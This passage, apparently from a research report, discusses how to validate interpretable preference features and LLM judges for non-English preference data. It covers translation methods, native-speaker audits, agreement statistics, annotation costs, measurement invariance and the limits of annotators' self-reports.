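A result from Zilinskas and colleagues also counts against a large role for language. The ranking from the French site had a rank correlation of 0.79 with LMArena's ranking for all languages and 0.78 with its ranking for French alone. If French speakers had strongly distinctive preferences, the French site's ranking should have matched LMArena's French ranking more closely. The comparison shows no sign of a shared French taste, but the test is weak because LMArena has fewer votes in French and the two correlations cover different numbers of models (49 and 40).

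Researchers could run a better test on the same votes. They could use WIMHF to learn features of the responses, estimate how each feature affects votes in English and in the other languages with the most data, and check the predictions on votes they had set aside. They should also control for which model wrote each response.

### What translated data can and cannot show

Machine-translated preference pairs often keep their English labels. What a dataset can show depends on where both the text and the choices come from.

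| Text | Choices | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | Original English labels | Whether embeddings and judges treat the same content alike | What speakers of the new language prefer |
| Translated from English | New choices by native speakers | Whether groups differ on the same content | Preferences about forms or topics missing from the English text |
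| Written in the language | Choices by native speakers | Preferences about local forms and topics | Whether a difference from English comes from the people, the prompts or the responses |

Translated pairs with English labels are useful for checking embeddings and judges but misleading for estimating preferences. Suppose English annotators favored formal responses by 10 points, and the translation program uses *siz* in formal responses and *sen* in informal ones. WIMHF would report a 10-point preference for *siz*, although none of the annotators had seen either word.

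Collecting new choices from native speakers removes this error. The five-country survey did this, using professional translators. This design is the best way to hold content constant while varying the people, but it limits what researchers can find. Zhang and colleagues dropped a few prompts that made little sense abroad, such as one about scoring well on the SAT, an American admissions test, and added none from the other countries. Cultures probably differ least on questions that work everywhere, so this selection may partly explain why the five countries looked so similar.

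Native text can cover culture-specific situations. A Turkish user can ask what to serve guests after a *mevlit*, and the responses can differ in how they address the mourner. But both the text and the annotators would then differ from those in the English data, so either could explain a difference in preferences. A study could have each group of annotators judge a shared set of translated pairs as well as a set of native ones. If Turkish and American annotators differed on the shared set, differences in the prompts and responses could not be the reason.

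Translation may also widen the range of responses. Because some models expressed more traditional values in Hindi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could generate responses in one language and translate them into another. This could add spiritual responses to a Turkish dataset. Native speakers would need to edit them before annotation. Otherwise, annotators might reject them for sounding translated, and this could appear in WIMHF's results as a dislike of spiritual content.

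## How annotators could validate features in non-English data

Movva and colleagues dropped non-English data so that they and their expert annotators could check the features directly. Anyone who applies WIMHF to Turkish or Korean pairs needs people who can check features in those languages. They also need a stricter check than the English one, in which three researchers gave 282 ratings to 47 features but did not have to compare the descriptions with actual responses.

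### Four questions and who can answer them

Researchers can ask annotators four questions about a feature, such as the one for offering spiritual reflections instead of practical details. Each question requires a different kind of annotator.

| Question | Who can answer it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Is the description clear? | A bilingual researcher | May not know how people in the community use a phrase |
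| Does it fit these two responses? | A native speaker | Cannot know why someone else chose |
| Is it why the annotator chose? | The annotator who made the choice | May misjudge their own reasons |
| Does it matter in the community? | Many members of the community | Each can speak for only part of it |

A bilingual researcher can tell whether an English description and its Turkish translation cover the same responses. But one who left Turkey as a child might mistake *Allah rahmet eylesin*, a common condolence, for a statement of faith and approve a description that doesn't fit the pairs.

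Native speakers are less likely to make that mistake, though fluency doesn't guarantee cultural knowledge. A Turkish speaker who grew up in Berlin may never have attended a *mevlit*. Even people who live in a culture have gaps in their knowledge of it. The native speakers in CARE knew the answers to only 17% of the questions about Japanese foods, places and similar things.

People who have lived in two cultures often notice customs that others take for granted. Guo and colleagues had international students write CARE's questions about social norms and everyday common sense, and told them to look for ideas in social media posts with phrases like "culture shock". Such students would be good at suggesting features that a Turkish study might miss. But they are a poor sample for the fourth question, because students who go abroad differ from most people at home.

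Only the original annotator can answer the third question. Another native speaker can say what would have mattered to them, but that would be a new preference and would not explain the original one.

### What native speakers found in Serbian

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne's study of Serbian, offers a practical template for such checks. Native speakers in the study judged a language model's paraphrases, not feature descriptions, so they answered a version of the second question, whether the text says what it should.

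Karne recruited two native speakers each for English, Russian and Serbian. Each judged 200 of the 300 sentence pairs, including 100 that both judged. For each pair, they decided whether the paraphrase kept the original meaning and whether it read naturally. The instructions listed changes that counted as errors, such as a reversed negation or a different number. Validators could reject a sentence as unnatural because it sounded wrong, without naming a grammatical rule. When a paraphrase failed either test, they wrote a better one.

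| | English | Russian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 96.0% | 90.7% | 70.7% |
| Corrected for meaning only | 11 | 0 | 57 |
| Corrected for naturalness only | 1 | 18 | 14 |
| Corrected for both | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| Same decision on shared pairs | 100% | 89% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | not reported | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The problems in Serbian had barely shown up in automatic checks. Every paraphrase had passed a filter based on LaBSE embeddings, with an average similarity of 0.919 in Serbian and 0.927 in Russian, but native speakers corrected three times as many sentences in Serbian as in Russian. Most corrections changed only one to three words, and a change that small can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its embedding.

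The two agreement statistics rank Russian and Serbian in opposite orders. Both have the form (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, but they estimate chance differently. The Russian validators flagged an average of 7.5% of the shared sentences. Two people who flagged sentences at random at that rate would agree 0.925² + 0.075² ≈ 86.1% of the time, so

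κ = (0.890 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861) ≈ 0.21

AC1 instead sets chance agreement at 2 × 0.075 × 0.925 ≈ 0.139, which gives

AC1 = (0.890 − 0.139) / (1 − 0.139) ≈ 0.87

Karne prefers AC1 because kappa can be low when nearly every answer is the same. AC1 is reasonable for deciding whether the sentences are usable, but it is a poor measure of whether validators agree on which sentences are bad. The Russian validators raised 15 flags on the shared sentences, and only 4 matched, from two sentences that both people flagged. In Serbian, 28 of 51 flags matched. A study of features should report these counts too, since the same problem arises when a property appears in few pairs.

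Karne also decided in advance how to resolve disagreements between validators. If only one validator corrected a sentence, the dataset used that correction. If both did and their versions differed, the sentence's number in the source collection determined which one was used. This rule kept Karne from picking a favorite, and it works well when the goal is one acceptable sentence. It would work badly for preferences, where two different answers may both be right.

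### How to audit an LLM judge

WIMHF needs thousands of labels, so people can check only a sample of the judge's work. Zhang and colleagues provide an example of judge accuracy by language. They built a judge to compare the values in two responses and tested it against their own labels for the responses from their five-country survey.

| Language | Traditional or secular-rational | Survival or self-expression |
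|---|---|---|
| English | 80.5% | 89.4% |
| French | 83.9% | 91.5% |
| Italian | 83.9% | 91.5% |
| Portuguese | 80.5% | 90.4% |
| Hindi | 80.5% | 88.3% |

These percentages are consistent with tests of 87 and 94 pairs. If those are the true numbers, the judge did equally well in English and Hindi on the first dimension and got one more pair right in English on the second.

The result is encouraging but narrow, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote the responses in English and the researchers chose sets with clearly distinct values, which professionals then translated. The test shows that the judge recognizes a clear English contrast after translation, but not how it handles text a Hindi speaker would write or a contrast that exists only in Hindi. On 120 less carefully selected English pairs from PRISM, a similar judge scored 85.8% on the first dimension and 78.3% on the second, so accuracy on one set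 of pairs only roughly predicts accuracy on another.

Each comparison was run twice, once with the responses in each order. A Turkish study should do the same, because a judge that favors the response shown first adds noise to every feature.

Agreement between several LLM judges is no substitute for human labels. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, three judges agreed with one another more closely than three people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 and 0.69). The judges' average score correlated with the people's average at 0.78. The benchmark's authors compare this favorably with the correlation of 0.71 between two individual people, but averages contain less noise than individual scores. If single raters correlate at r, the averages of two panels of three should correlate at about

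3r / (1 + 2r) = (3 × 0.71) / (1 + 2 × 0.71) ≈ 0.88

So a second human panel would probably have matched the first more closely than the judges did. The judges may agree with each other so well partly because they make the same mistakes.

Human auditors should compare two responses, as WIMHF's judge already does, rather than score one at a time. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* summarizes a study of Indian languages in which people and LLM judges agreed more when choosing between two responses (an average kappa of 0.49) than when scoring them individually (0.31).

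Auditors should also say whether both responses read naturally, since annotators may reject a response that sounds translated. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian annotators found generated dialogues coherent but often too formal, with expressions that seemed to come from English.

A cheaper approach is to start from labels made on English translations. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a lead annotator labeled machine-translated conversations. Two native speakers per language then checked those labels against the original text and changed some of them, which suggests that translation had altered how some replies came across. Agreement between the native speakers was high (kappa of at least 0.80), but they had started from suggested labels, and two people who accept the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong. People who audit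 a judge should record their own answer before seeing the judge's.

### Translating the descriptions and instructions

If auditors work from a poor translation of a feature's description, their labels can make a good feature look bad. Many survey organizations used to rely on back-translation, in which one person translates a question and another translates it back into English. They considered the translation successful if the result closely matched the original.

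Back-translation catches omissions and gross errors, but a translation can pass this check and still mean something different to readers. For example, *manevi* is an obvious Turkish word for "spiritual", and a second translator could easily turn it back into "spiritual". But *manevi* also covers moral and emotional matters, and *manevi destek* is the ordinary phrase for moral support. Turkish auditors might therefore mark a secular response as *manevi* because it comforts the mourner. Fidelity measured against their labels would then fall, even though the back-translation looked perfect. Back-translation also encourages translators to use stiff, literal wording because it is the easiest to reverse.

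Large cross-national surveys such as the European Social Survey use team translation. Two translators work independently, then meet with a reviewer to compare versions, and someone with authority over the questionnaire settles any remaining disagreements. The team tests the translation on ordinary respondents and records its decisions. For this feature, one translator might choose *manevi* ("spiritual") and the other *dinî* ("religious"), which would prompt them to ask what the feature responds to. They could then read some response pairs and write a description with examples, such as prayer or life after death.

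The team should translate feature descriptions in both directions. If GPT-5 writes a Korean description that distinguishes *-yo* from *-seumnida* endings, the English version should quote the endings, because "polite" could describe either one.

### A protocol and its cost

The following plan covers one language and 20 features, close to WIMHF's average of 19.6 features with significant descriptions per English dataset. Repeating the English clarity check would take only 120 ratings (20 features × three raters × two questions), but the other checks need far more work.

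| Task | People | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate instructions and descriptions | Two translators and a reviewer | Drafts, meeting and pretest | 12 |
| Rate clarity | Three bilingual researchers | 120 ratings | 1.5 |
| Check fit | Eight native speakers | 400 pairs, each read by two people | 40 |
| Collect and match reasons | 30 annotators and two readers | 300 choices with explanations | 30 |
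| Test edited responses | Two editors and 100 annotators | 200 edits and 1,000 choices | 33 |
| Ask about importance | The same 100 annotators | 20 minutes each | 33 |

The estimated hours total about 150, assuming, for example, that an annotator takes three minutes to read a pair and answer four questions about it. At the $28–90 an hour that Community Alignment's annotators earned, wages would be $4,200–13,500 per language, or roughly $17,000–54,000 for three new languages plus English. The study should include English for comparison, because a result of 70% in Turkish means little if the same check gives 72% in English.

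To check how well each feature's description fits, researchers draw 60 response pairs on which the feature is non-zero and 20 on which it is zero. A native speaker reads each pair with four descriptions and says which response, if either, shows each one more. The speaker doesn't know the features' values, the judge's labels or which response won.

The 20 pairs with a value of zero are decoys. If two readers independently pick the same response in one of these pairs, the feature has probably missed something, but if they pick different ones, they are probably guessing.

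With 1,600 labels, the judge's overall agreement with native speakers has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, and its agreement on a single feature has one of about 8. Researchers should also calculate fidelity from the native speakers' labels and compare it with the judge's fidelity on the same pairs. The standard error of that difference is roughly

√(2(1 − ρ) / n)

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels and n is the number of pairs. Suppose that the judge gives the spiritual feature a fidelity of 0.33 and native speakers give it 0.18, because the judge counts every *Allah rahmet eylesin* as spiritual. With ρ = 0.7 and 60 pairs, the standard error is 0.10, so the gap of 0.15 could be chance. Another 200 pairs would cut it to about 0.05. It makes sense to start small and spend more on features that look suspicious or have large win-rate changes.

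New annotators could choose between two responses and explain their choice in their own language. Community Alignment required explanations in English, even for conversations in French or Hindi. A French annotator who disliked being addressed as *tu* would have had to explain this in English, which doesn't distinguish *tu* from *vous*.

Two readers then compare each explanation with eight descriptions in random order, four of active features and four of inactive ones. In English, GPT-5's match rates for active and inactive features differed by 27 points. With 300 explanations, such a difference would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

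Readers should also record whether the annotator liked or disliked the property, a distinction GPT-5 was told to ignore. This can depend on the request. Across Community Alignment overall, sustainability makes a response less likely to be chosen, but Movva and colleagues include an explanation in which an annotator praises a description of a Barcelona restaurant for its local and sustainable ingredients.

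**Edited responses.** Editing responses tests a feature without relying on annotators' explanations of their choices. For each of the five most important features, editors take 40 responses and change only the relevant property, for example by replacing *sen* with *siz*, or a sentence about prayer with a secular one of the same length. New annotators then make 200 choices per feature between original and edited versions. A 60–40 split would be nearly three standard errors from an even one.

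The test can separate two explanations that are confounded in ordinary preference pairs. If spiritual responses to a mourner mostly use *sen*, editors can change only the pronoun or only the prayer.

To help judge which features are important, annotators should describe what a good answer would contain before they see any features. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with about 200 people in each of five countries before their large survey. Participants could describe an alternative when none of the responses met their expectations, and they wrote their own ideal responses to four prompts. Answers like these can reveal a preference that no response in the dataset satisfies.

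The annotators then rate ten real features and five decoys, which are plausible descriptions that don't predict choices in that language. If they rate the decoys as highly as the real features, they may be agreeing that every sensible-sounding property matters.

A team with half the money should keep the fit check and the edited responses, which together take about 73 hours. These two tasks test what the feature responds to and whether it affects choices. The other tasks mostly help interpret the results.

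### Recruitment and pay

Karne found validators through personal networks and paid them $125–200 per 200 pairs. This is a reasonable way to find people who can judge grammar, but a bad way to learn what a community prefers, because friends of friends tend to have similar educations and social class.

Community Alignment's hourly pay for annotators varied by country and education. Different rates for the same task could affect how carefully people work and make annotators in one country look less consistent than those in another. Researchers comparing countries should aim for pay that is equally attractive in each and publish the rates.

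Quality checks can also change who remains in a sample. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks. Some checks were attention tests with one relevant response and three absurd ones, such as a recipe for someone who wanted a science essay. Tests like this work in any language because the right answer doesn't depend on taste. Auditors also graded the annotators' written explanations, which were in English, so a thoughtful annotator with weak English could have received a low grade. Letting annotators write in their own language avoids this, but the study then needs auditors who can read that language.

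Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Researchers who don't pay for such help will end up with mostly young annotators and may mistake their tastes for national ones. Community Alignment's Indian sample was also 69% male, although its researchers had aimed for an even split.

### Measurement invariance

Even after native speakers confirm a description, the feature may register the same difference more strongly in one language than in another. Survey researchers call the condition they need measurement invariance, which means that an instrument measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. They test it in stages, and a simple model shows how the stages apply to a feature. Let h be how much more spiritual response A is than response B, according to native readers. The feature's value in language L is then

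z = ν_L + λ_L·h + error

The weakest stage, configural invariance, requires z to rise with h in both languages, so it fails if the Turkish feature responds to a courtesy phrase instead of spiritual content. Metric invariance also requires λ to be the same in both languages, so that an equal difference in content produces an equal difference in the feature. Scalar invariance requires ν to be the same too.

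In WIMHF, swapping the two responses reverses the signs of both z and h, so if the order is random, ν should be close to zero in every language. The important comparison is therefore between the values of λ.

Professionally translated pairs allow that comparison if bilingual readers confirm that the translations kept the contrast. If the spiritual feature averages 1.2 in English and 0.6 on the same pairs in Turkish, λ is half as large in Turkish, which roughly doubles the Turkish coefficient. Multiplying that coefficient by 0.5 puts it on the English scale if the error term is small.

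Annotators in one country may give everything higher importance ratings, which changes ν. The decoys help correct for this. Suppose Turkish annotators rate a real feature 6 out of 7 and the decoys 5, while American annotators rate them 4 and 3. Both groups rate the real feature one point above the decoys, so the gap between 6 and 4 is not good evidence that Turkish annotators care more about the feature.

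### How to interpret disagreement

When two native speakers disagree about a pair, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may read the text differently. Asking each person to judge some pairs again two weeks later helps to tell these apart.

Suppose that people repeat their own answer 90% of the time but agree with each other only 70% of the time. Assume two possible answers and a fixed chance of error. If two people held the same view on every pair, they would also agree 90% of the time. Where their views differ, they would agree only 10% of the time, through errors. If their views differ on a share d of the pairs, then

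0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × d = 0.7

which gives d = 0.25. About a quarter of the pairs would involve a lasting difference in how people read or judge the responses. If people repeated their own answers only 70% of the time, error alone could explain all the disagreement. Memory of the first answer can make people look more consistent than they are, so the two sessions should be well apart.

How researchers should handle a lasting disagreement depends on the question. If readers disagree about whether a response is spiritual, the description may be vague, or the phrase may have different connotations in different regions. The researchers should ask the readers why they disagree and then rewrite the description. If readers disagree about whether a mourner would want the spiritual response, there is nothing to correct. The researchers should report the split and check whether it follows region, age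 or religious practice.

Researchers who already have an answer in mind can easily treat a difference as an error, as Gureja and colleagues did when native speakers preferred a harmful response to a refusal. In a study of preferences, that would discard the differences the study is meant to find.

High agreement also needs to be interpreted in light of how much the responses differ in quality. The close agreement in CARE comes from second annotators who each rated responses to 75 questions, and the responses came from nine models that ranged from fairly weak to very strong. People can easily agree that a wrong answer is worse than a right one but may still disagree about two good answers that differ only in tone.

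### When people misreport their reasons

Annotators may not know the reasons for their choices, an objection that applies to every method that asks for those reasons. Movva and colleagues cite *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgments and offer plausible explanations instead. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

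Asking people to confirm a description may be even less reliable than asking them for an explanation, because the description gives them a plausible reason. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested something similar in July 2026. About 450 people each made 20 choices between ways to handle moral dilemmas, and another 449 did the same with movies. In two of the three versions of the task, the program followed each choice with three guesses about the person's preferences, for example that they liked emotional depth. Some participants kept or removed each guess, and others corrected it on a five-level scale.

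The researchers then fitted one model to each participant's choices alone and another to the choices and the feedback. Participants compared the two resulting descriptions of their preferences. Positive numbers in the last column mean they favored the description based partly on their feedback.

| Choices and type of feedback | Change in prediction accuracy | Preference for the description with feedback |
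|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Movies, keep or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Movies, five levels | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

For movies, participants' feedback on which guesses to keep or remove had no measurable effect on accuracy, yet they clearly preferred the description that used it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers adjusted the models' settings before measuring accuracy, while participants saw descriptions produced with the original settings. Participants may also have preferred the description because they helped shape it. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat "yes, that's me" as proof that a feature drove someone's choices.

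Feedback improved predictions in the other three cases, so it can still be useful. The experiment suggests that researchers should test feedback against choices the person hasn't made yet. If a Turkish annotator says they prefer secular responses, that statement should help predict their next ten choices.

Another check is to show annotators two descriptions, their own and that of a random annotator from the same country, and ask which is theirs. If 100 Turkish annotators picked their own only about half the time, as they would by guessing, their approval of it would mean very little, because they would probably have approved someone else's too.
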